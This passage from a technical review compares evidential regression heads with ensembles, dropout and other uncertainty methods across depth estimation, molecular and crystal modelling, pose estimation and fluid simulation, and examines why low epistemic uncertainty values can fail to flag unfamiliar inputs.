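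A possible reason is that the evidence regulariser penalises evidence whenever the prediction differs from the label, even if the label is wrong. Faulty labels therefore lower ν on familiar images and reduce the contrast with unfamiliar ones. Nair and colleagues found that the evidential network's uncertainty became unreliable on a synthetic sine curve once 10% of the targets were outliers. Depth cameras regularly produce faulty readings, so a robot's training data may resemble the data in this experiment more than the cleaned data.

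### How hard is it to tell a room from a street?

A street differs from a bedroom in almost everything that could affect a network, including layout, light, objects and distances, which are much greater outdoors. A crude detector that looked for sky in the upper part of the image might do well too. Someone who sends an indoor robot onto a road usually knows that its surroundings have changed, so they need a warning less than someone whose robot has moved to an unusual building.

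The shift is also large enough to make the depth predictions almost useless. *UfM* (2026), which estimates uncertainty partly from disagreement between several views of a scene, tests a depth network on outdoor sequences from forests, roads and cities, where the network's accuracy is close to zero. Calibrated uncertainty for errors this large would require much higher entropy than the ensemble provides. Disagreement cannot exceed the range of the predictions. If five networks trained on rooms predict that a building is between three and five metres away, their spread is at most two metres, even if the building is sixty metres away. That spread could be large enough to flag the input as out-of-distribution and still greatly understate the error.

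Smaller shifts are harder to detect, and good results on streets do not automatically carry over to them. *EvidMTL* (2025) trains one network to predict both depth and the type of object at each pixel. It uses NYU Depth v2 for training and ScanNet, another collection of indoor scenes, as OOD data. With the usual evidence regulariser, ν was extremely low and the predicted depth error was uniformly high, so a user could not use it to decide which predictions to reject. The training set had only 795 images, far fewer than in the 2020 experiment, so the size of the shift may not be the only reason the results differ.

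*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) proposes a broader test for networks trained on the NYU rooms. Its OOD images come from Places365, a large collection of photographs of indoor and outdoor places, so a method has to detect unfamiliar interiors as well as scenes with sky and traffic. The test measures the AUROC and the false-alarm rate when a method detects 95% of the OOD images. Separate results for the indoor and outdoor images would be more informative, since a good average could come mostly from the outdoor ones.

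### A heuristic can still be useful

Meinert and colleagues still see a use for the method, arguing that the exact size of the uncertainty value matters little if a high value only leads the system to reject a prediction and ask a human. A heuristic that needs no OOD examples for training is then "still highly valuable". For example, a depth network that stops a robot when it leaves the building is useful even if its score mixes data noise with epistemic uncertainty.

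This defence is sound for an alarm that someone has tested on the kind of shift that will occur in use. Frequent false alarms, such as stopping the robot in front of every mirror, may lead people to ignore the alarm or raise its threshold. When the alarm misses an unfamiliar room, nobody checks the prediction. Meinert and colleagues themselves tell practitioners to validate the method's predictions carefully.

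The same argument applies to the Gaussian standard deviation, which is simpler to train and needs no λ. Hüttel and colleagues call tuning λ one of the biggest drawbacks of evidential learning. A team that only wants to trigger human review should therefore try the Gaussian network first, and add the evidential head if it catches more unfamiliar images at the same false-alarm rate.

The defence does not apply to systems that use the uncertainty value itself. A robot may weight depth maps by their uncertainty when combining them, so an error in scale changes the combined map. A researcher may use the epistemic value to decide where to collect more data. If that value includes noise, the researcher would photograph more mirrors, which would not help.

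## Comparisons with ensembles and dropout on scientific and human data

Other groups have compared evidential heads with ensembles and dropout on molecules, crystals, human poses and satellite images. Few measured OOD detection directly, as the depth experiment did. Most checked whether a method gives its highest uncertainty to the predictions with the largest errors, sometimes on test data far from the training data. In the study that varied this distance most, the evidential head did best near the training data, but its performance relative to an ensemble worsened further away.

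### Forces between atoms

Chemists simulate a material by computing the force on every atom, moving the atoms a tiny step and repeating. Computing the forces from quantum mechanics is slow, so many simulations use a neural network trained to predict them from examples. If the atoms reach an arrangement unlike those examples, the network can predict inaccurate forces, and the simulated atoms may collide or fly apart.

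In *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials does not consistently outperform model ensembles*, Tan, Urata and colleagues (2023) compared four ways to anticipate such failures: an evidential head, an ensemble, a network that outputs only a mean and a variance, and a Gaussian mixture, which estimates how densely the training data fill the network's internal feature space. They did not test dropout. Quantum calculations contain almost no noise, so nearly all of the uncertainty should be epistemic. An evidential head that treats all variance as epistemic, as the one in the cubic experiment nearly did, is therefore not at a disadvantage on this problem.

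The team scored each method on four measures. Two concern ranking: the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when uncertainties and errors have exactly the same order, and an AUROC for finding structures with large errors. The other two concern the size of the uncertainties.

| Material | Training data | Test data | Result for the evidential head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten small organic molecules | 1,000 snapshots per molecule | 1,000 more from the same simulations | Best on three of the four measures |
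| Ammonia | 78 shapes with energies of 0–5 kcal/mol | 200 shapes with energies of 0–100 kcal/mol | Behind the ensemble and the mixture on all four |
| Silica glass | 1,590 structures | 402 structures with much larger energies and forces | Fairly good ranking, but arguably the worst of the four methods |

The Gaussian mixture had the opposite pattern on the first two materials. It came last on the organic molecules, though within the error bars of the other methods, and was among the best on ammonia. This fits the earlier finding on medical images that feature-based scores are better at detecting unfamiliar inputs than errors on familiar ones.

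On the organic molecules, the evidential uncertainties spanned eight orders of magnitude because training pushed ν, α − 1 and β towards zero. The theory predicts this fall for ν. The epistemic uncertainty is β/(ν(α − 1)), so when all three values are near zero, a small change in one can change the result greatly. If β is 0.0001 and both ν and α − 1 are 0.01, the uncertainty is 1, and lowering ν to 0.001 raises it to 10. Tan and colleagues also found that these near-zero outputs often made training numerically unstable.

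They then used each method's uncertainty to look for gaps in the training data. A search started from a known structure and moved the atoms to raise the uncertainty while avoiding structures with implausibly high energy. The team computed the true forces for the structures the search found, added them to the training set and retrained the models. If high uncertainty points to real gaps, simulations should be more stable after retraining.

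They did on ammonia. Before the search, 42% of simulations with the evidential network remained stable, compared with 50% with the ensemble. This difference reflects the accuracy of the forces more than the quality of the uncertainties. Two rounds of new data raised the share of stable simulations by 30 to 40 percentage points for the evidential network, the ensemble and the mean-variance network, and by 52 points for the mixture.

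On silica, the evidential search found structures with lower energies than any in the training set, but adding them did not make the simulations more stable. The ensemble's search found structures with large forces. Its simulations stayed stable for much longer after one round, though a second round reversed some of the gain. Tan and colleagues conclude that evidential regression "was not the preferable alternative in any of the cases". That conclusion is harsh for the organic molecules, where evidential regression did best on most measures, but reasonable for simulations that regularly leave the training data.

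### Crystals and drug-like molecules

The most favourable recent comparison is in *Evidential Deep Regression for Universal Density Functional Theory Hamiltonian Models*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026). Their network predicts a crystal's Hamiltonian, a matrix from which physicists calculate how the crystal's electrons behave. They trained on 4,000 crystals and tested on 500 from the same collection. They compared the evidential network with an ensemble of four networks, dropout with four passes and a mean-variance network.

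The evidential network ranked its errors about as well as the ensemble, and better than dropout or the mean-variance network. It also had the highest AUROC for identifying the 10% of crystals with the largest errors, though the ensemble made the most accurate predictions. The mean-variance network also came last on the ammonia data. Together, these results are some evidence that an evidential head can be better than a mean-variance network, even though the latter worked well on streets and rooms.

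The advantage cannot come from separating noise from ignorance, however, because Liu and colleagues used the total variance as their score. They did not validate the epistemic part separately, since its interpretation is still disputed. They also changed the regulariser, replacing the prediction error with

tanh(error / typical size of the target),

which rises with the error but never exceeds 1. This limits how far the large errors early in training can push ν and α down.

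Liu and colleagues then trained the evidential network on 43,915 crystals. On 5,478 test crystals, the Spearman correlation between uncertainty and squared error was 0.81. Excluding the most uncertain 15% reduced the average squared error from 1.47 to 0.62 eV², and the 99th percentile from 16.63 to 3.72 eV². A laboratory could therefore check that 15% with a full quantum calculation and avoid most of the worst errors.

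Liu and colleagues also tested 636 crystals proposed by a generative model, after removing any that matched a known crystal in both symmetry and chemical formula. The average error in the matrix elements rose from 0.62 to 1.10 meV, but the correlation between score and error fell only to 0.74, so the score remained useful for ranking errors. They did not compare the new crystals' scores with those of familiar ones, so this is not a test of OOD detection. They also did not run the ensemble or dropout on the new crystals.

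Gruich, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction*, test the epistemic value indirectly, by using it to correct predictions. Their method looks up training molecules that resemble the new one and moves the prediction towards their measured values. In the simplest version, the prediction moves by the fraction

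K = epistemic / (epistemic + noise of the neighbour)

of the distance to the neighbour's value. For a neighbour with an identical structural fingerprint, the method sets this noise to the aleatoric value. K then equals 1/(1 + ν), the same share that the training loss fails to determine. With ν = 0.03 the prediction moves 97% of the way to the neighbour's value, and with ν = 100 it moves 1%.

If such corrections improved predictions, that would be some evidence that the network outputs sensible values of ν. The full method reduced the root-mean-square error on 14 of 16 datasets, with a median reduction of 19.4%. But much of this gain came from a separate network that chooses the neighbours. When the method chose them by structure alone, the median reduction was 5.1% on datasets where similar molecules tend to have similar properties. For inhibitors of the enzyme CDK2, the better choice of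 neighbours increased the reduction from 7.9% to 42.4%. Gruich and colleagues also tuned two other settings on validation data, which could partly compensate for poor values of ν.

The idea of using the uncertainties as a guide goes back to *Evidential Deep Learning for Guided Molecular Property Prediction and Discovery* (2021), by Soleimany and colleagues. According to Gruich and colleagues, that work applied evidential learning to molecular graphs and used the two kinds of uncertainty to choose which molecules to measure next. Three of its six authors had also developed the original method, so it is not a fully independent test. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) lists evidential regression among the available methods but describes ensembles as the strong practical baseline across molecular datasets.

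### Human poses and satellite images

Bramlage, Karg and Curio (2023), in *Plausible Uncertainties for Human Pose Regression*, trained networks to locate people's joints in photographs. They compared an evidential head with Monte Carlo dropout, which used 50 passes through the last three layers, but did not test an ensemble. They evaluated both on test images from the training collections and on BDD100k, a set of driving images the networks had never seen. Both methods located about 89% of joints to within a fifth of the torso's diameter on one of the training collections and about 65% on the driving images.

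The table gives the calibration error of the epistemic uncertainty, meaning the average gap between the nominal and actual coverage of its intervals. Recalibration uses labelled examples to learn a correction that narrows this gap.

| Images | Evidential, before | Evidential, after | Dropout, before | Dropout, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO, familiar | 0.054 | 0.006 | 0.031 | 0.008 |
| BDD100k, unseen | 0.060 | 0.018 | 0.115 | 0.044 |

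Dropout was better calibrated on the familiar images before recalibration, but the evidential head was clearly better on the unseen driving images, which represent a realistic shift. This does not show whether epistemic uncertainty can detect unfamiliar images, because the evidential head could be well calibrated on the driving images even if its epistemic values there overlapped heavily with those on familiar images. The aleatoric uncertainties needed recalibration even more than the epistemic ones, with an initial error of about 0.2 for both methods on MS-COCO.

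Bramlage and colleagues then tried to raise the evidential head's two uncertainties separately. They first added random noise to the joint positions in a simulated training set. The aleatoric value increased, as it should, while the epistemic value barely changed. The predicted variances were still generally smaller than the added noise.

Bramlage and colleagues next covered people's wrists with white, grey or blurred patches. Larger patches raised the aleatoric value, as expected, because a hidden wrist could be in several places. The epistemic value rose by less in absolute terms but by the same proportion, so ν, the ratio of the two values, stayed about the same. The patches raised the network's estimate of noise without lowering its estimate of the evidence behind the prediction. An alarm based on the epistemic value could still go off for a covered wrist, but it would give a user no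 more information than one based on the aleatoric value. The researchers suggest that the dependence on the single output ν may be the cause.

Evaluations on satellite images are mixed. *Deep Evidential Regression for Sparse Forest Height Estimation from Multimodal Satellite Imagery* (2026) compares an evidential U-Net with an ordinary one and finds similar accuracy. The evidential uncertainty is higher in difficult areas, such as forests with trees of very different heights. Both networks occasionally predict trees in treeless background areas. An uncertainty estimate can flag these errors only if it is high in those areas too.

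*Uncertainty-Guided Edge Learning for Deep Image Regression in Remote Sensing* (2026) uses uncertainty to choose which images a network trains on next. Evidential regression and dropout both led to larger errors than another estimator, DBR, especially in the early rounds, when the network has trained on few images and a good uncertainty estimate should be most valuable.

### Ensembles and dropout under shift

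An evidential head that matches an ensemble may still be unreliable, because ensembles and dropout also have trouble with unfamiliar inputs. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. None was an evidential head, so the benchmark evaluates only the methods that evidential heads are compared with.

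The team tested each method on data from the training distribution, on a soft shift that still overlapped the training data, and on a hard shift. In five datasets, the hard shift went beyond the training range. For example, the team trained the methods to predict the strength of concrete up to 28 days old, then tested them on older concrete. In the other two, the hard shift was a new type of jet engine fault and an air-quality sensor's first winter.

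| Average over seven datasets | Deep ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% intervals, no shift | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Coverage, soft shift | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Coverage, hard shift | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Root-mean-square error, no shift (share of target range) | 0.051 | 0.052 |
| Root-mean-square error, hard shift (share of target range) | 0.362 | 0.229 |

Eleven of the methods give an interval for every input, and under the hard shift their average coverage ranged from 0.40 to 0.75. The ensemble's intervals were usually wider where its errors were larger, with a median correlation of 0.65, but they were still too narrow. Its networks extrapolate in nearly straight lines, so their disagreement grows only if those lines diverge. Such intervals could still be used to flag unfamiliar inputs. On a dataset about the drag of yachts, errors grew seventyfold on such inputs, but even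 a tenfold increase in uncertainty may be enough to detect them.

The one method that could abstain trained a classifier to distinguish the training inputs from the inputs that needed predictions. Such a classifier estimates the likelihood ratio that is optimal for OOD detection, and training it requires a sample of the new inputs but not their targets. The method abstained on 98% of the points in the five datasets that required extrapolation. It abstained less often on the new engine fault, where it made predictions 63% of the time, because the sensor readings overlapped widely with those in the training data.

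Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, measured how much epistemic uncertainty rises under a shift, but also did not include an evidential head. To create the shift, they moved examples with the most extreme 5% of values of two important features from the training data to the test set, where they made up roughly half of the examples. The deep ensemble had ten members.

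| Average epistemic variance | California housing, no shift | California housing, shift | Diabetes, no shift | Diabetes, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.001 | 0.386 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.013 | 0.176 | 0.027 | 0.029 |

On the housing data, uncertainty rose sharply for both methods, especially the ensemble. The ensemble's root-mean-square error rose only from about 0.10 to 0.18, an average squared error of about 0.03. Its total variance was 0.417, so it was far too uncertain on average, whereas in the engineering benchmark it was too confident. Dropout's root-mean-square error rose to about 0.54, an average squared error of about 0.29, which is slightly more than its total variance of 0.226. An ordinary network with a variance output also became less certain, with its predicted noise variance rising from 0.011 to 0.044.

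On the diabetes data, neither the epistemic values nor the prediction errors changed much. The flat values are therefore reasonable estimates of regret but useless for detecting the shift, much as in D'Angelo and Henning's thought experiment. Ensembles might seem not to work for OOD detection if tested only on the diabetes data, even though they would seem to work very well on the housing data.

### Why the rankings differ

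The studies that include an evidential head differ in almost every choice that could affect its rank.

| Study | Test data in the comparison | Competing methods | Evidential score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | From familiar to far higher energies | 4 or 5 networks; no dropout | Epistemic variance |
| Liu and colleagues | Crystals from the training collection | 4 networks; 4 dropout passes | Total variance |
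| Bramlage and colleagues | Familiar and unseen photographs | No ensemble; 50 dropout passes | Both variances, separately |

The severity of the shift probably matters most. Training fits the evidential head's total variance directly to the size of the errors on the training data, so on similar inputs this variance can include errors that every network would make. An ensemble's disagreement misses these shared errors, which may be why the evidential head ranked errors so well on the organic molecules and the crystals. Far from the training data, the evidential head loses this advantage, while the ensemble can still compare its networks' predictions. On this evidence, an evidential head can replace a small ensemble for finding errors near the training data, but there is little reason to expect this under a severe shift.

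The studies also used different uncertainty scores. Liu and colleagues compared the evidential head's total variance with the ensemble's disagreement, which excludes noise. Tan and colleagues used the evidential head's epistemic variance, which depends on the poorly determined ν. The same head, with the same outputs, could do well in the first comparison and badly in the second.

Differences in accuracy also complicate the rankings, because each method's score depends on how well its uncertainty identifies its own errors. Suppose a single network fails on every crystal containing a certain element. Those failures are large and easy to predict. An ensemble that has learned the element makes only smaller, more scattered errors, which are harder to rank. Its AUROC could be lower even though it would serve a user better. The definition of a large error also varies. Liu and colleagues count the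 worst 10% of crystals, whereas Tan and colleagues set the threshold at the 20th percentile, so most structures count as having a large error. They report that moving the threshold makes little difference to their results.

The spread of the predictions is a noisy estimate when there are few networks or dropout passes. If the predictions at an input follow a Gaussian distribution, the variance estimated from M of them has a relative standard error of √(2/(M − 1)). This is 82% for four predictions, 47% for ten and 20% for fifty. Averaging over many atoms or pixels reduces the noise, so the problem is worse when the output is a single number, such as a bone age. Adding dropout passes only increases prediction time, so a comparison that uses four passes may understate how well dropout can perform.

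The evidential head also depends on its regulariser. Gruich and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for all 16 datasets, while Liu and colleagues used 0.1 with an error term that cannot exceed 1. Bramlage and colleagues weighted the evidence as 2α + ν instead of 2ν + α, which halves the direct penalty on ν. A better λ might improve any of these results, but it is hard to find without OOD examples. In the engineering benchmark, improvements from tuning on familiar data correlated with improvements on new data at 0.33 without a shift, 0.40 under the soft shift and 0.04 under the hard shift. Lawal and colleagues did not tune a λ, but there is no obvious reason for it to behave better than the settings they did tune.

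### When an ensemble is worth its cost

In the molecular study, training the ensemble took about five times as much time and memory as training a single network. In the crystal study, it took about four times as much computation. For human poses, training and prediction were up to three times faster with the evidential head than with dropout.

In a search for new materials, the quantum calculations that check a network's predictions take the most compute. Suppose that one such calculation takes as much compute as 1,000 network evaluations, and that a laboratory screens 10,000 crystals and checks the 1,500 most uncertain. Using four networks instead of one adds 30,000 evaluations, equivalent to 30 quantum calculations. Leaving aside the one-time training, the ensemble saves compute overall if its ranking lets the laboratory skip more than 30 of its 1,500 checks without missing more errors.

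A molecular simulation leaves much less room for extra evaluations. Simulating one nanosecond of silica in steps of 0.25 femtoseconds, as Tan and colleagues did, takes four million steps, so an ensemble of four networks needs 16 million evaluations. Running the simulation with one network and evaluating the other three at every hundredth step would add only 3% to the evaluations needed for one network alone. But it would lose the accuracy gained by averaging the forces, and it could miss a failure that develops between two checks.

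BatchEnsemble, the method that Blørstad and colleagues studied, needs less computation than a full ensemble. Its members share the same large weight matrices, and each adds a few small vectors, so a single vectorised pass computes every prediction. On the shifted housing data it was about as accurate as the full ensemble, and its epistemic variance rose from 0.001 to 0.073. A fair test of an evidential head's speed advantage would therefore include a method like this as well as five separate networks.

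## What a value near zero means

An epistemic value near zero is a reason to trust a prediction only if someone has checked, on inputs of the same kind, that low values go with small errors. A network that has learned the task well can output a tiny value, but so can one that has merely memorised its training data, and either can do so for an input unrelated to the task.

### A large ν or a small width

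Written with the predictive width w in place of β, the epistemic value is

α/(α − 1) × w²/(1 + ν).

The factor α/(α − 1) is always greater than one, so the value is always larger than w²/(1 + ν). It can therefore be near zero only if ν is very large, w is very small, or both. The table shows some possible outputs of a bone-age network, all with α = 3.

| Output of the head | ν | w (months) | Epistemic standard deviation (months) | Aleatoric standard deviation (months) |
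|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Large ν | 10,000 | 5.5 | 0.07 | 6.7 |
| Small width | 4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Small width, little evidence | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

With ν = 10,000, the predicted mean is supposedly accurate to about two days, but the estimated noise still has a spread of 6.7 months. A doctor who looks at both uncertainties would at least see a wide interval. With a small width, both uncertainties are tiny and nothing in the output suggests that the prediction is doubtful.

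In the last row, ν stands for a small fraction of one virtual observation, yet the epistemic standard deviation is only 0.12 months. So a low epistemic value does not even mean that the head has output a lot of evidence. Recording ν and w along with the epistemic value takes no extra effort and shows which case applies.

### How small training errors lead to both

Overfitting can push the width w towards zero. For a single training example with error e, L_NLL is smallest when w = |e|, whatever the value of α, so a flexible network can keep lowering its loss by fitting the training targets more closely and shrinking w to match. If it fits a target exactly, L_NLL becomes log w plus terms that depend only on α, and each tenfold cut in w lowers the loss by another 2.3, without limit. The evidence regulariser does not contain w, so it does not penalise small widths.

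*Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* reports signs of the same effect in a related setting, where a separate network learned a Gaussian width for the average prediction of an ensemble. With about 100 or more members and noise-free data, the errors divided by the predicted widths clustered around +1 and −1, as one would expect if each width matched the size of its error.

Small errors also weaken the regulariser's downward pull on ν, which is 2λ|y − γ|. For an average error of 6 months and λ = 0.01, the pull is 0.12. If the network memorises its X-rays until the average error is 0.06 months, the pull drops to 0.0012, which does little to stop the likelihood term from raising ν to narrow the curve. Amini and colleagues intended the regulariser to disappear for accurate predictions, but for the same error it is just as small when the network has memorised the target as when it has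 learned to predict it.

*Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* provides evidence of a large ν. Its regression task is to predict a quantity that determines how often particles collide in a certain way. The data contain no noise, so all of the error comes from the model and should count as epistemic. With λ = 0.01, however, the epistemic uncertainty was much smaller than the aleatoric, so ν was well above one. The predictions were off by only about 0.003%, so the regulariser's pull on ν was around a millionth, compared with 0.05 in the cubic experiment. The network's errors were just as small on test data, so it had not overfitted, and the pull therefore fades in networks that generalise well as well as in those that overfit.

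ν can be large when errors are small, but it does not have to be. The targets for the organic molecules that Tan and colleagues studied were also almost free of noise, yet ν fell towards zero.

For familiar inputs, held-out data can expose overfitting. If the errors on new hand X-rays are six months and the predicted widths are a tenth of a month, the model will badly fail a calibration test. But neither training nor a calibration test on hand X-rays checks the values of ν and w for an elbow X-ray.

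### What happens when the regulariser is weaker

In the cubic experiment, the epistemic value outside the training interval fell to zero as Amini and colleagues lowered λ. Raising λ inflated this value but barely changed the aleatoric uncertainty.

This comparison is the clearest evidence against trusting a low value by itself. Every run uses the same cubic curve and training interval, so a network trained with a small λ has learned no more about the curve at x = 6 than one trained with λ = 0.01. Only the penalty differs, yet one network outputs high uncertainty there and the other almost none.

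Overfitting might also weaken the regulariser at a fixed λ. The regulariser depends on λ only through the product λ|y − γ|, so making the errors a hundred times smaller weakens its effect on ν as much as making λ a hundred times smaller. On the cubic problem, noise keeps the average error near 2.4 unless the network starts to fit the noise. The error can fall much lower if the dataset has little noise or the network is large enough to memorise the data.

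A user tuning λ would have trouble noticing the problem. Amini and colleagues could see which values worked because their plots extended past the training data. Held-out data from the training distribution would not have shown this, because the likelihood does not determine ν. Amini and colleagues list tuning λ among the method's primary limitations.

### Five methods on simulated flow

*Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues, 2026) compares five kinds of epistemic estimate on three increasingly severe shifts in fluid simulations. Simulating a liquid molecule by molecule is very slow, so some programs do it only inside a small box and use ordinary fluid dynamics for the flow around it. The paper studies a neural network meant to replace the molecular simulation in the box. An autoencoder compresses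 the velocities in the box to a short code and expands them again, and a recurrent network predicts the code for the next time step. If the uncertainty estimate reliably detected unfamiliar inputs, the program could return to the molecular simulation for them. A falsely low estimate would let an unchecked prediction into the rest of the flow.

The training data came from the wake of a cylinder, where vortices break away in a regular rhythm. Held-out data from the same wake served as familiar inputs. There were three OOD datasets:

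- **Extrapolated flow:** boxes in the same simulation but far from the training positions, where the vortices are fading.
- **Couette flow:** steady flow between two plates, in which the velocity changes linearly from one plate to the other.
- **Random values:** numbers in a similar range with no physical meaning.

Each method's score was its epistemic uncertainty averaged over the velocity field. The table gives the AUROC for each OOD dataset, with the Brier score in brackets. A Brier score is the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome, so lower is better. To compute it, Ebert and colleagues rescaled the uncertainties to between 0 and 1 and compared them with a yes-or-no threshold, here the median for familiar data.

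| Part tested | Method | Extrapolated flow | Couette flow | Random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Deep ensemble | 0.952 (0.301) | 1.000 (0.242) | 1.000 (0.244) |
| Autoencoder | Gaussian process | 0.998 (0.257) | 1.000 (0.238) | 1.000 (0.287) |
| Autoencoder | Evidential head | 0.615 (0.177) | 0.718 (0.178) | 0.783 (0.200) |
| Autoencoder | Monte Carlo dropout | 0.610 (0.410) | 0.550 (0.369) | 0.649 (0.445) |
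| Autoencoder | Laplace approximation | 0.485 (0.341) | 0.004 (0.141) | 0.683 (0.527) |
| Full network | Deep ensemble | 0.541 (0.269) | 0.574 (0.244) | 0.720 (0.204) |
| Full network | Gaussian process | 1.000 (0.136) | 1.000 (0.130) | 1.000 (0.130) |
| Full network | Evidential head | 0.988 (0.159) | 0.964 (0.164) | 0.999 (0.154) |

The Laplace approximation, which estimates how far the trained weights could move without spoiling the fit, gives the most direct example of misplaced confidence. Its AUROC of 0.004 on Couette flow means that almost every unfamiliar sample had a lower uncertainty than almost every familiar one. (The paper's text gives about 0.04, which is also close to zero.) A user who accepted the most certain predictions would have accepted the Couette flow first. The Brier score for the same case is the best of any method on the autoencoder, so these Brier scores are a poor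 guide to detection.

On the autoencoder, the evidential head did better than chance but far worse than the ensemble. Its AUROC of 0.615 means that an unfamiliar sample from the extrapolated flow scores below a familiar one nearly four times in ten. Even random values were hard to detect. Ebert and colleagues call the evidential results competitive, which is a fair description for the full network but too favorable for the autoencoder.

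The evidential scores span an unusually narrow range, but they do not gather near zero. Ebert and colleagues plotted each method's scores as multiples of its average score for familiar flow. The evidential scores run only from about 0.95 to 1.10, while those of the other four methods extend to 10 or more. Even random values therefore raised the evidential score by roughly a tenth at most. Ebert and colleagues interpret the plot as showing some overlap between familiar and unfamiliar flow, with a noticeable overall shift to the right.

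The values at individual points in the box could still cluster near zero, because averaging over the field would hide such a cluster. The study also includes box plots of the unaveraged values, but these show only a few summary values and can easily obscure a second cluster.

The results for the full network almost reverse the ranking of the ensemble and the evidential head. The ensemble did worse because its recurrent networks had all been trained with the same autoencoder and were then paired with different ones. This mismatch caused disagreement that had little to do with unfamiliar inputs. For the evidential head, Ebert and colleagues combined the outputs of the two parts, and they suggest that accounting for the dependence between them improved detection. They report only one AUROC for each case, so it isn't clear how much of the rise from 0.615 to 0.988 would remain after retraining.

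Some of the other comparisons are also uneven. Ebert and colleagues chose the Gaussian process's settings partly for how well they separated the OOD datasets, which inflates its nearly perfect scores. They also adjusted an offset in the evidential outputs, which slightly improved separation. Dropout switched off only one unit in a thousand because higher rates made the predictions worse, so its repeated predictions could hardly differ. Each dataset had five simulation runs. Comparing five runs with five others would give AUROC values only in steps of 0.04, or 0.02 with ties, so the reported values must come from smaller pieces of the runs. Pieces of the same run resemble each other, so the AUROC values are less certain than the number of pieces suggests.

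### How a high average can hide missed inputs

An AUROC of about 0.6 is also possible when the average score is much higher for OOD inputs than for in-distribution ones. Suppose a hospital sends a bone-age network 900 hand X-rays and 100 other images, which are OOD. The epistemic variances of the hand X-rays are spread evenly between 1 and 2. Sixty of the OOD images have a variance of 20, and the other 40 have a variance of 0.01.

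An OOD image scores above a hand only if it is one of the 60, so the AUROC is 0.60. The average variance is 12.0 for the OOD images and 1.5 for the hands, which on its own would make the detector look excellent.

Changing the threshold does not help, because any threshold that lets even one hand X-ray pass without an alarm also lets all 40 low-scoring images pass. To catch them, the hospital would have to raise an alarm on every image. A threshold that flags 5% of the hands catches 60% of the OOD images. If the scores instead formed two overlapping bell curves of equal width with the same AUROC, it would catch only about 10%.

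If the hospital accepts the 40 most certain predictions without review, all 40 will be for images that aren't hands. The damage can be greater in a system that combines predictions by weighting each one by the inverse of its variance, a common statistical method. Those 40 images make up 4% of the total but would receive about 86% of the weight.

A developer who knew about this pattern could catch every OOD image in the example by flagging unusually low values as well as unusually high ones. This would not help with the overlapping scores in the flow study, and it would also flag predictions whose low values are correct.

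### Clusters and values that fail to rise

The closest published case of such a split is on the organic molecules studied by Tan and colleagues. When they plotted evidential uncertainty against error, the points formed two tiers instead of a single rising band, which they suggest may explain the method's poor calibration there. The test molecules came from the same simulations as the training data, so the plot shows that an evidential head can produce separate groups of high and low values, but not that unfamiliar inputs end up in the low group. On the ammonia data, the network that outputs only a mean and a variance also produced two tiers, while the evidential scores formed a triangle, so the pattern is not unique to evidential networks.

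Neither Tan and colleagues nor Ebert and colleagues report a cluster of OOD inputs with epistemic values near zero. The better-documented failure is that the value stays at its usual level when it should rise. A detector misses these inputs just as it would miss inputs with values near zero, because both fall below its threshold.

Pasini, Arlotti and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation methodology for disentangled uncertainty quantification on regression models*, tested for this failure by withholding training data. They used seven years of weekly demand for industrial gas in 29 areas, divided into groups with low, medium and high variability. They trained one model on all the training data and another after removing 98% of the medium group's data, then compared the two on test data from all three groups. They did this with a deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout, a random forest (a collection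 of decision trees) and an evidential network.

With all the data, the evidential network's prediction error equalled the ensemble's, and its intervals covered 94.4% of the targets, close to the intended 95.65%. After the removal, every method's error rose on the medium group. The epistemic indicators of the other three methods also rose, but the evidential network's did not rise significantly.

The indicator in this test was −ln(1 + σₐ/σₑ), where σₐ is the aleatoric and σₑ the epistemic uncertainty. For an evidential head, σₐ/σₑ depends only on ν, so the result means that ν did not clearly fall when nearly all the relevant data disappeared. The aleatoric uncertainty did not change significantly either, so the epistemic uncertainty is unlikely to have risen much.

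Pasini and colleagues repeated the test in eight variants on real and synthetic data. The ensemble and dropout passed almost all of them, and the evidential network failed almost all. The researchers had tuned the evidential network's settings but do not rule out better ones. Removing the low-variability group gave weak results for every method, perhaps because the remaining groups still contained enough information to predict it.

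### Low values that are correct

An epistemic value that stays low on an unfamiliar input may be right. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* includes such a case. Its training data excluded collisions in which the combined mass of the outgoing particles was between 160 and 240 GeV, but its test set included them. Inside this gap, the uncertainties of an ensemble and a Bayesian neural network rose, while the evidential network's epistemic and aleatoric uncertainties stayed flat.

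This result only superficially resembles the failure in the gas-demand test, because the evidential network predicted the missing collisions as well as the other methods did, and their errors in the gap were not much larger than elsewhere. The quantity changes so slowly in this region that a network can fill in the gap from the data on both sides. The ensemble and the Bayesian network overestimated their total uncertainty there. As on the diabetes data in the previous section, the flat value was a reasonable estimate of regret but useless as a detector.

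The evidential network's value might have stayed flat over a difficult gap too, so it does not show that the network identified this gap as easy. The researchers expect much worse predictions where the quantity varies more, but did not test that case. They also don't specify which version of the head they used for the gap. In their earlier tests with local noise, they used one that ties ν to α instead of using the regulariser.

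### How to check a low value

The gas-demand and particle-collision tests had the same evidential result, but it meant opposite things in the two tests, and only the prediction errors showed the difference. A user should therefore first check the errors of the predictions with the lowest epistemic values. On held-out data with known targets, this means sorting the predictions by epistemic value, taking perhaps the lowest 5%, and looking at their largest errors as well as the average.

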